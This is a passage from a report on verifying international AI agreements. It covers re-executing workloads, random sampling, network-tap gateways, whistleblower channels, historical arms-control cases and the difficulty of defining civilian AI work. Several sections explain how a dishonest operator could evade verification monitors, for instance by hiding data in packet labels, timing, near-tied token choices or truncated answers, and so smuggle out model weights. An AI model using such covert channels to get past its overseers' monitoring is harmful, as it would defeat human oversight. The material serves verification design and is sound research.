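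Re-execution can also cover training. The Prover would save the weights at intervals, and the Verifier would rerun the training from one saved version to check whether it produces the next. A dishonest Prover might forge records of training that never happened, or design data and code to fool the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

Two parties who disagree about the result of a long computation can settle the dispute by repeating only a small part of it. *Verde* (2025) describes a method that narrows the disagreement first to one step of training or inference, then to one operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation. If the parties halved the disputed stretch each time, about 20 comparisons would find the first step where their results differ among a million.

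### What a failed check means

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the Prover cannot produce the traffic, or produces traffic with the wrong hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the Prover may have misdescribed the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with one another, the check produces no result and the disagreement needs a separate investigation.

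The ambiguous cases could damage an agreement because a Prover that can blame every mismatch on a cosmic ray has less reason to fear detection. They could also soon end the agreement if the Verifier treats every software error as cheating. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its usual false alarms, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. Those steps have yet to be worked out.

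### Why a repeated calculation may not match

A common and harmless cause of mismatches is that computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

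AI chips keep more digits, but they add a great many numbers, in an order that can depend on how many requests they are handling at once. A language model produces text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. If two candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

The hash of the repeated answer would then not match, even though the Prover had done exactly what it declared. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the recorded tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model instead of requiring identical text. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the trusted copy uses the same random seed, the number that determines those choices. An honest Prover's tokens should nearly always match the predictions, and the exceptions should be near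 ties between candidate tokens. If the Prover had secretly used a different model, its tokens would differ from the predictions more often.

This makes re-execution practical on ordinary equipment, but the Verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance.

### How many jobs to check

Repeating every job would require a second data center as large as the first, so the Verifier samples at random, as nuclear inspectors do. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one false record is:

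1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give the example of a Prover that misreports 0.1 percent of its records. If the Verifier checks 3,200 records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96 percent. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so a very large site needs no more checks than a small one. The Prover has to hand over the hashes of its records before it learns which records the Verifier will check, because otherwise it could falsify only the others.

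If a check exposed a false record only half the time, the same 3,200 checks would have about an 80 percent chance of exposing at least one. If rounding differences caused one in 10,000 honest records to fail, 3,200 checks of an honest site would have a 27 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Sampling can detect undeclared work that recurs often, but it is likely to miss a single small job. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1 percent of the work is equivalent to 100 chips running all day. A job as small as the fine-tuning of ChatBIT, the Chinese military model, would take about 5 of the site's 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the number of records were proportional to chip time, the Verifier would need about a million checks of that day's records for a 90 percent chance of finding the job. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and think that checks from outside the chip suit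 agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

### Why rivals distrust each other's chips

Each side has reason to distrust taps and checking computers made by the other. A tap made by the Verifier might steal the Prover's secrets, and one made by the Prover might leave traffic out. Governments readily have such fears, as China did when it suspected back doors in Nvidia's H20 chip.

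Inspecting the chips would not prove that they can be trusted. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical impurities that control its transistors. The change adds no parts and leaves the layout the same, so it is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

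Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers largely give up on a shared, trusted processor. Each side would trust only its own processor, and both would inspect the few parts that control where data can go. The most important of these is the optical splitter, which copies the light in one fibre into two. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres, with no software or circuits, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

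### A gateway for all of a site's traffic

Cankaya and Kryś's team has applied this principle to a whole data center. Their proposed gateway would sit on every data link between the site and the outside world and have three tasks:

- **Hashing.** The gateway hashes the content of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. A splitter gives the Prover a copy of whatever goes to the Verifier, so the Prover can recalculate the hashes and make sure that nothing else is leaving.
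- **Removing hidden messages from packet labels.** Every packet of data carries technical labels, some of which the sender can choose freely. A sender that picks port number 5,000 or 5,001 can send one bit per connection, which at 1,000 connections a second comes to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces these choices with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and a device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
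- **Removing hidden messages from timing.** A sender could also encode a message in the gaps between packets. The gateway collects the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule.

The design also has to stop the Verifier from guessing the Prover's secrets. If each hash covered only a word or two, the Verifier could hash every likely phrase and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover sensible passages of up to about seven tokens within a month. Making each hash cover a longer passage prevents this.

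Storing the traffic is affordable. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

The largest remaining leak comes from the small differences that re-execution has to tolerate. Whenever two tokens are nearly tied, a dishonest Prover can choose between them to send a hidden message, and the Verifier will take the choice for a rounding difference. The researchers estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to:

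200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

In the worst case, a Prover could smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in less than three days by hiding it in ordinary answers to customers.

The best remedy is to make the calculation exactly repeatable, so that no difference is acceptable. The researchers point out that many systems already give identical results if they use the same chips and software and handle the same number of requests together. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that does this more generally for its V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed. The Prover would have to record all the relevant settings, and the Verifier would need either identical chips or software that imitates them. Imitation is very slow, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that it takes about 10,000 times as much computing as running the real chip.

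### What the gateway leaves out

The gateway works only if data has no other way out of the building. Guards and sensors would have to rule out signals sent by radio, through the power lines or by heat, in a building that the Prover controls. The designers treat this as a separate problem. They also focus on sites where language models answer customers' requests. Training moves far more data between chips, and most of that traffic never reaches the edge of the site.

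The gateway makes the results of a secret job hard to take out, though it does not directly prevent the job from running. It is a strong obstacle if the result is a large model, but military work can have very small results. The designers consider a Prover that cuts off some of its answers and blames failing hardware. The point at which it cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens can carry 13 bits. With about 96 failures a day, a normal rate for 200,000 chips, the Prover could leak roughly 1,000 bits a day. A position anywhere on Earth, accurate to about 10 metres, takes 43 bits, so this leak could carry the locations of more than 20 targets a day.

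Cankaya and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious failure rates or adding fake failures to mask the message. They acknowledge that nobody has yet studied what a cheat could achieve with so little outgoing data. They also place no limit on messages hidden in the incoming traffic, so an army could disguise its instructions as customers' questions.

The design also does not cover the second of the four goals, judging whether a declared job complies with the rule, or the search for hidden sites. The gateway supplies trustworthy records for other systems to examine.

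### What exists so far

Many of the parts needed for these checks are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has used 60 devices to tap and time-stamp its network traffic, and telephone companies use taps to carry out wiretap orders. Nvidia sells chips with confidential computing. But taps used for verification would have to be secure against the government of the country where they are installed, a requirement that a stock exchange's taps don't have to meet.

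Nobody has built the complete gateway. The designers say their proposal still needs testing, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Parts of the wider system are now in trials. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on one rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. These trials should show whether the methods work at all, but results from one rack may not hold at a site with 100,000 chips.

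Even basic choices are still open. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* explains that "hashing all network traffic" could mean hashing whole packets, only their contents, or files reassembled from many packets. Training clusters also pose physical difficulties. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks whether optical splitters would leave enough light for the fast links between chips to work, and suggests starting with a demonstration for inference only.

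Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors but only three include re-execution. One reason may be that re-execution needs a secure cluster that both sides trust not to leak. In 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called such shared infrastructure "a tall order". It said most technical methods would need years of research, but inspectors with physical access could often replace them.

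Checks inside the chip would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the new features. By then, chip manufacturing may be spread across more companies, which would make it harder to ensure that every chip has the features. Ansari also argues that governments should aim for chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than wait for chips that nobody can tamper with.

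A simpler method restricts what the chips can do, so the Verifier has less to reconstruct. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference, and Amodo has built a prototype. The Verifier would not need to read anyone's data, but it would learn nothing about the questions the chips were answering.

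### When the description is true and the job is military

Suppose a transport company declares that it used a certain model to plan routes for 300 lorries between numbered depots. The isolated clusters repeat the calculation and get the same routes. This proves that the company used that model and gave it those instructions, but it doesn't show what the lorries are carrying, since the result would be the same for flour or artillery shells.

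The clusters can still provide evidence that a power meter cannot, because they hold the text of the requests. If a request named an enemy brigade and asked for a plan to attack it, a program inside the cluster could detect this and report a failed check without revealing the text. Cankaya proposes using AI systems as inspectors to read the sampled records this way. This would be a real improvement on measuring electricity, and might catch a careless user or make a military one work harder to disguise its requests.

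But the program needs a rule, and Cankaya acknowledges that the intended purpose of a job can be hard to define in code. A newspaper that asks for a summary of the fighting will mention brigades too. A rule strict enough to catch every military request would also catch requests from journalists and historians, while a lenient one would miss the request about lorries. The Prover could also test requests on a copy of the system until they passed. Cankaya proposes keeping the old records so that the Verifier can re-examine them with newer programs that the Prover could not have anticipated. Better programs would find more clues in a request, but they could not detect a purpose that the user never wrote down.

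Baker and colleagues describe methods that could verify a limit on weapons data in training, for example, but they leave it to others to show that such a limit achieves its aim.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires operators to declare their chips' workloads and provides for re-executing workloads to check the declarations. It is meant to stop dangerous training while allowing existing AI services to continue. An army that used an existing chatbot to plan an attack could declare the job as inference, and re-execution would confirm that the declaration was true.

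## Evidence of intent from documents, staff and intelligence

If an army planned an attack with an ordinary chatbot, the computation might show no sign of its purpose, but the officers who ordered the work would know what it was for. A larger project also needs a budget, contracts and instructions to staff, and these usually state the purpose because engineers need requirements to work from. The secret decree on Buran listed military aims that photographs of the shuttle could not show. Vitaly Katayev conceded in an internal note that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty while Soviet diplomats were still denying the violation.

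Suppose a company trains a model to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs and says it is for traffic surveys. Its chips, code and power use could fit that description. If the contract names an artillery command as the customer and requires the model to find tanks under camouflage nets, the description is almost certainly false, because hardly any traffic survey would involve such a contract. But documents show intentions only at the time of writing, a military customer can sign through a front company, and a small group can agree on a purpose without writing it down.

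### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and at about the same time decided to use genetic engineering to develop a new generation of biological weapons. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories whose official purpose was civilian. That purpose was plausible because growing bacteria for vaccines requires much of the same equipment as growing them for weapons.

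Even one of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, at first believed the work was civilian. In 1974 the Defence Ministry offered him a laboratory of his own, nominally to work on vaccines and crop protection, and he set out to recruit 400 scientists for what he thought was basic research. He realised the laboratory's real purpose only once it was running, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

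*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow protested privately about the programme. Soviet papers that Hoffman obtained show how officials had prepared for such questions. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry had proposed giving the Americans some information about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down. A day after the ambassadors' protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Gorbachev a misleading history of the programme. In August Shevardnadze told Secretary of State Baker, "We have no biological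 weapons."

American and British experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Ken Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992 after 17 years at Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work. Also in 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the convention.

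The defectors' knowledge was limited. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. Much of the Defence Ministry's part of the programme is still secret, and under Vladimir Putin Russian officials again call the whole programme defensive.

Zilinskas also describes a true declaration that was not believed. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Their leader complained that the visit was superficial. For years afterwards, the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks senior KGB officials knew this was false but did not necessarily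 tell decision-makers.

### Iran's nuclear archive

In early 2018 Israeli agents took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files from a secret archive in a Tehran warehouse. Israeli officials estimate that this was a fifth of the archive. In January 2019 a group from Harvard's Belfer Center went to Israel to see samples. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) concluded that between 1999 and 2003 Iran had an approved and budgeted plan to make five nuclear weapons and test one underground.

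Outsiders had long wondered whether Iran's leaders had ordered a bomb or whether engineers and the Revolutionary Guards had gone further than the leaders knew. Inspecting centrifuges could not have answered that question, but at least one document indicates that a committee approved the plan. Its members at the time included President Mohammad Khatami and Hassan Rouhani, who later became president.

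The documents about the end of the programme matter most for judging civilian declarations. Iran ordered a halt in 2003, and work stopped at large, identifiable sites, but the programme's managers kept some research going and divided it in two. Scientists would openly do work that had a plausible civilian reason, such as improving neutron measurements, and do the rest in secret. *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, 2018) dates this reorganisation to the middle of 2003. An inspector who visited the open half would have seen genuine research that civilian physicists also do, but the planning documents connected it to a weapon.

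The documents also contradicted the IAEA's 2015 conclusion that Iran's weapons work never got beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and some relevant skills. Arnold and colleagues call that conclusion wrong, because by late 2003 Iran appears to have finished a weapon design and to have been preparing factories, though it had barely begun to produce the nuclear material. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues describe one site that the IAEA had not known was part of the programme. Israeli officials told one of them that Israel had not known either until it read the documents.

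Israeli officials chose what the Harvard group saw. Nobody in the group read Farsi or was an expert in authentication, and they could not rule out that other documents in the archive supported Iran's side. Iran says the archive is fake. The group still found it convincing because the documents were detailed and matched public information. That seems reasonable for the years the documents cover, but most of them end in the mid-2000s, so they provide little evidence of what Iran has wanted since.

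### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. Iraq said the tubes were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. Although rockets are weapons, this claim raised the same problem as a civilian declaration, because such tubes might also be used to make centrifuges for enriching uranium.

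The CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. In October 2002 most agencies nevertheless endorsed the CIA's view in a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). The estimate predicted that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

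After the IAEA's inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, Iraq gave them design documents, purchasing records, committee minutes and samples, and they interviewed the staff. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, a statement to the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003, traces the rocket design back to before 1987, when Iraqi engineers measured a few imported rockets and tried to copy them. The project then went through several committees, each of which changed the specifications. Less than two weeks before the United States and its allies invaded, the inspectors reported that the tubes were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges.

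After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The CIA had worried most that Iraq wanted them made far more precisely than a simple rocket seemed to need, and the group's interviews help explain why it did. In 2000, a committee trying to make the rockets more accurate cut the permitted variation in a tube's mass from 150 grams to 30. An engineer then demanded walls twice as even as necessary, reportedly to make sure the tubes passed military quality control. Some of this precision was excessive, as the CIA had thought, but the reason was bureaucratic caution. The Survey Group still found details that this did not fully explain. For example, just before the war Iraq was making rockets from cruder tubes of its own.

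The presidential commission's 2005 *Case Study* of the failure accepts that suspicion was a reasonable starting point. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and disclosed it more fully only after Hussein Kamil, the official who had ordered the concealment, defected in 1995. The commission criticises analysts for treating Iraq's explanation as a "cover story", although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Soviet analysts had made the same mistake when they called the American shuttle's civilian flights a cover.

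### Who would know that an AI declaration was false

A state that lies about its computing has to involve some of its own people. Baker and colleagues list the employees who would probably know about each kind of violation, and the table summarizes their list.

| What the owner conceals | Who would probably know |
|---|---|
| The true nature of a declared job | Researchers who worked on it, managers who ordered it, and anyone who disguised it to pass technical checks |
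| An unreported job at a declared site | The same groups, and the staff who manage the cluster |
| A whole site | All of these, and builders, maintenance workers, guards, accountants, lawyers and suppliers of chips or power |

Their list is for rules about models, data and code. For a rule about civilian use, the best witnesses might be different people. Researchers can know exactly what they trained without knowing who will use it, much as Pasechnik did not know at first what his laboratory was for. Someone who negotiated the contract, sent the invoices or installed the model at an army base is more likely to know.

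Faking the technical checks would take rarer skills. Baker and colleagues interviewed two academics, who estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and Europe at least 200. A Verifier might be able to identify most of the leading ones and offer each a way to report being approached by a government.

### Reporting channels, interviews and rewards

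Encrypted messaging does little to protect an employee whose employer is filming the screen. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the owner regularly send relevant staff to a building the Verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit would not identify a whistleblower. The Verifier could compare the staff list with publications and social media, and ask questions that only someone in that job could answer. If the owner sent impostors, any of them could reveal the deception.

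During the visit, employees could use a computer supplied by the owner to read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides would watch the employee but not the screen. The owner would then know that the Verifier had not copied its secrets, and the employee could report a false entry without the employer seeing the response. The two sides would agree beforehand on what staff may disclose, which might include a description of a forbidden project but not a copy of its code.

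Interviews can also expose people who intend to reveal nothing, because colleagues telling the same lie may contradict one another. In Iraq, fear of the government hindered the interviews. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), Iraq named 430 key people from its old nuclear programme, and inspectors interviewed 17 of them at places the inspectors chose. At first the scientists refused to talk without an Iraqi observer, and later they insisted on taping the interviews. Only two ever agreed to a private, untaped interview. The Agency had worked out how to interview scientists abroad and guarantee them asylum, but the inspections stopped before it could do so. Most of the interviews still helped, partly because inspectors could compare the answers with documents.

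Money can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information helps to bring in, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A scientist who exposed a secret military project might need asylum more than money, and might refuse both asylum and money if relatives had to stay behind.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* ranks whistleblower programmes and interviews among the checks likely to work, and unlike most of the technical checks, they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because a government could restrict the work to a few loyal people and watch them closely.

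### What the law protected in 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but not to a foreign government. The Act also excludes lawful activities of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would not protect a salesperson who revealed that a supposedly civilian cluster was doing lawful work for the Pentagon.

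The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Because the AI Act exempts purely military systems, secret military work will usually not be a breach. The whistleblower law would more readily protect someone who reported that a system its owner called military was also doing civilian work.

Secrecy laws are a greater obstacle. An American with a security clearance can take a classified concern to an inspector general or, by a set procedure, to Congress, but passing it to a foreign Verifier would normally be a crime. In 2023 China widened its espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security. The penalties can be severe. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center, gave a British newspaper photographs of weapons work there. Israel had described the center as peaceful. Israeli agents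 abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A reporting channel between rival states would therefore work only if each state changed its laws to permit specific disclosures to the Verifier and employees trusted it to keep its word.

### How many people can keep a secret

Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, leaving out most of the people who built and ran the data centers. With so many people involved, a leak may seem inevitable. If each person independently has a chance *r* of reporting in any year, the chance that at least one of *N* people reports within *T* years is:

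1 − (1 − *r*)^(*N* × *T*)

For a project with 300 people that lasts two years, an *r* of one in 1,000 gives a 45 percent chance of a report.

Biopreparat suggests that the rate could be much lower. It had 25,000 employees in the 1980s, according to The Spectator (1993), and its first defector left about 16 years after its founding, which amounts to at most 400,000 person-years of work. Even if only a tenth of the employees knew the truth, the rate would be about one defection a year for every 40,000 people who knew, and the same AI project would have a 1.5 percent chance of exposure. A single defection is a poor basis for an estimate, and few Soviet scientists could travel abroad, but the comparison suggests that the freedom to report matters far more than the number of people who know.

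A military project can also be much smaller than these. Six researchers wrote the paper on ChatBIT, the military model built from Llama. Even at the higher rate, a secret team of six would have only about a 1 percent chance of exposure in two years. Teams will probably shrink further as AI systems do more of the programming. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require those systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A secret project would then need someone to remove that behaviour, and that person could disclose the project.

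### False reports and fabricated evidence

Rewards also attract false reports. If one employee in 2,000 made a mistaken or malicious accusation each year, a programme covering 20,000 people would receive ten a year even if every company was honest. Baker and colleagues recommend paying only for allegations that someone else can confirm.

Before the Iraq war, the American government failed to confirm an informant's claims about mobile biological weapons factories in Iraq. Nearly all its information about the factories came from this one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A presidential commission found that defence officials had failed to check his reliability and that CIA analysts trusted him too much because he told them what they already believed. Intelligence leaders did not pass on their doubts about him to Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the case against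 Iraq to the United Nations.

In AI, an employee's report could be much easier to test. At a very large site, it could take about a million random checks to find a job as small as ChatBIT's fine-tuning. If an employee named the job and the date, the Verifier would need only a handful, and it could mix them with its ordinary random checks so that the owner would not realise anyone had talked. This would work if the employee claimed that the owner had misdescribed a job. If the claim was that a truthfully described job served an army, the Verifier would still need the contract or a second witness.

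### Intelligence that is hard to share

Intelligence agencies do not need the owner's cooperation to gather evidence. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than finding them itself, according to Baker and colleagues, who advise against letting an international body do its own spying because that would expose its members to new risks. A Verifier would therefore depend on the intelligence that governments chose to share.

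Governments have good reasons to withhold intelligence. Sharing a detail known to only five people can expose the source, and sharing an intercepted message can reveal which codes have been broken. Sometimes the material itself is dangerous to publish. Israel gave all the material it took from Iran to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France, but the Harvard group advised against publishing it in full because it included nuclear weapon designs. In Iraq, the IAEA repeatedly asked governments for information it could act on. It received more towards the end, but wrote in its final report that the "nature and extent" of this information remained limited.

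Material that governments share may be false. Several states gave the IAEA documents about an alleged agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The Agency compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the documents were forged. It also warned that this did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium. A Verifier could similarly check a leaked AI contract against bank payments and the company's other correspondence, if it had access to those records.

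Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each would want to expose the other's cheating. That gives both a reason to look hard, but also to exaggerate. A third country that could not examine the evidence would have trouble telling a real discovery from a fabrication like Curveball's.

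## Whether a civilian workload can be defined, and rules that do not need the definition

Even if two governments had the contract, they could disagree about whether a job was civilian unless they had already agreed on what "civilian" means. A treaty could define a civilian workload by its user, by the data that trained the model, by what the model can do, or by where its outputs go. A model that finds objects in satellite images is a good test of all four definitions because it can count wheat fields or pick targets.

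### One model and four definitions

Both uses exist and draw on similar research. *From General to Specialized* (2025) tested two foundation models (large models that others adapt to particular tasks) on mapping crop types, tracking growth stages and estimating harvests. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) cites ordinary public work such as FCOS, a general method for finding objects in pictures.

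Suppose a company trains a model on public satellite images in which people have labelled fields, buildings and vehicles. The table shows how each definition would classify four jobs that use this model. Here a job counts as military if its results are meant to help someone attack, and classifications that are wrong by that standard are in bold.

| Job | By user | By training data | By capability | By outputs |
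|---|---|---|---|---|
| A farm ministry counts wheat fields | Civilian | Civilian | **Military** | Civilian |
| An army maps crops to plan food aid after a flood | **Military** | Civilian | **Military** | **Military** |
| A mapping company finds tanks and sends their positions to an artillery unit | **Civilian** | **Civilian** | Military | Military |
| A mapping company publishes a map of large vehicles so that an artillery unit can download it | **Civilian** | **Civilian** | Military | **Civilian** |

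The training data and capability columns each contain the same answer for all four jobs, because both definitions classify the model and the jobs all use the same one. Any label for the model is therefore wrong for some of the jobs.

**User.** Paperwork can often show who the user is, and the American licences for H200 chips already depend on it. A treaty could also count a company's customers as users. The test would then give the right answer for the company that sends tank positions to the artillery, as long as the artillery unit signed the contract in its own name. But the treaty could not cover people who obtain the model later. *TESSERA v2* (2026) describes a general model for interpreting satellite images, which was trained using a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The users during training were civilian by any ordinary standard, but the developers plan to release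 trained versions, and nobody can list everyone who will download them.

A rule could ban training on images labelled as weapons, which is the most direct way to build a target finder. However, a model can learn to recognise vehicles from pictures of lorries, and an officer who sees 30 vehicles heading for the front can tell that they are military. The ban would also stop a charity from training a model to find wrecked tanks, which may have unexploded shells inside.

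Of all these tests, the sharpness of the images comes closest to working, because it replaces purpose with something an inspector can measure. *TESSERA v2* uses images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, and the optical images have pixels at least 10 metres across. A field of 10 hectares fills 1,000 of these pixels, while a tank 7 metres long is smaller than one. In a commercial image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same tank would fill about 270. A rule that allowed only coarse images would permit most crop mapping and prevent the model from recognising individual tanks. It would also prevent aid workers from assessing earthquake damage house by house, and an army could still use coarse images to find airfields and large ships.

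Inspectors could test a model's capability by showing it secret pictures and counting how many tanks it finds. A model that can find lorries for a traffic survey would probably do well, so the test would classify many civilian models as military. Even a narrow program can have military uses. *Transfer Learning for Onboard Cloud Segmentation in Thermal Earth Observation* (2025) presents a method for detecting clouds in images from small satellites, to help monitor wildfires and drought. According to its impact statement, the techniques could, with modification, serve military or intelligence satellites.

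A low score would not prove much either, because the owner could train the model to fail the test or fine-tune it afterwards. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study security devices that would attach to AI chips and prove what the chips had done. They find limits on measured capability difficult to implement, because the tests would have to withstand an owner determined to cheat.

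A rival cares most about where a model's outputs end up, but several people or systems may process them first. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, and warns that the results may feed into other AI systems that recommend targets. A Verifier who followed a translated sentence one step from the first model would find an analyst reading it, which could also happen at a newspaper or an aid agency.

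Combining the definitions does not help with these four jobs. If one "military" answer is enough, all four jobs are military, including the farm ministry's. If all four answers must be "military", none of the jobs is military. If a majority decides, only the army's food aid job is military.

These cases are deliberately difficult, and many real jobs would be easier to classify. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible" because they are the same technology in different settings. That is too strong, since governments can regulate settings, for example by forbidding a company to sign contracts with an army. But the paper is right that examining the model alone could not separate the two.

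### A small military job in a large civilian cluster

Suppose that governments agreed on a definition anyway and wrote a program to apply it to records of past jobs. They would still have to find the military job. A civilian cluster of 10,000 chips that runs for 90 days provides:

10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

An army then uses 64 of those chips for three days to fine-tune a satellite-image model on pictures of tanks:

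64 × 24 × 3 = 4,608 chip-hours

This is about 0.02 percent of the total, but it is still a substantial job. If the chips are H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, they perform about 7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 800 times the estimate for ChatBIT, the Chinese military model.

If the number of records is proportional to chip-hours, the chance that 3,200 random checks include at least one record from this job is:

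1 − (1 − 0.000213)^3,200 ≈ 0.49

The Verifier would therefore pick at least one of the job's records about half the time, but would catch the army only if the program flagged a picked record as military. If the program flags one in ten such records, the chance of catching the army falls to about 7 percent.

False alarms are a bigger difficulty. Suppose the program recognises every military record but wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian ones. The 3,200 checks would then produce about 32 false alarms and, on average, 0.7 correct flags, so inspectors would investigate about 47 civilian records for each military one. Making about 10,800 checks would raise the chance of picking at least one military record to 90 percent, but false alarms would rise in proportion to the number of checks.

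In discussing limits on military models, Baker and colleagues caution that small-scale AI "may often suffice for narrow applications", and the army's job is an example. Even 1,000 chips running for two months, which is less than their methods are designed to check, would provide over 300 times the job's chip-hours. They would expect to verify a rule covering 90 percent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because an owner could add a few forbidden images with very little computing.

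They see one possible exception. If a large model's weights stayed encrypted and only approved chips could decrypt them, network taps or security features in the chips might account for even small uses of that model. This would not help with a small model, or with one whose weights anyone can download.

The army does not need the civilian cluster. Sixty-four chips fit in eight servers, which would draw less power than the container-sized sites that satellites are unlikely to find. A large cluster is far more useful for training the original model than for adapting it later for the army, and that original training may be entirely civilian. Governments that want to slow military AI by controlling large clusters would therefore have to limit civilian work too, in which case they would no longer need to define it.

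### Caps on computing power

A cap could limit the number of AI chips in a country or the amount of computing that goes into any one model. Aarne and Petrie think that effective tracking of the supply chain would be enough for a cap on chips, without any check on what the chips do. Governments would have to agree on which chips to count, but American export rules suggest that this is possible. Aarne and Petrie observe that after the United States updated its definition in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal ways around the rules. The definition was therefore clear enough that buyers had to break the law to get the chips.

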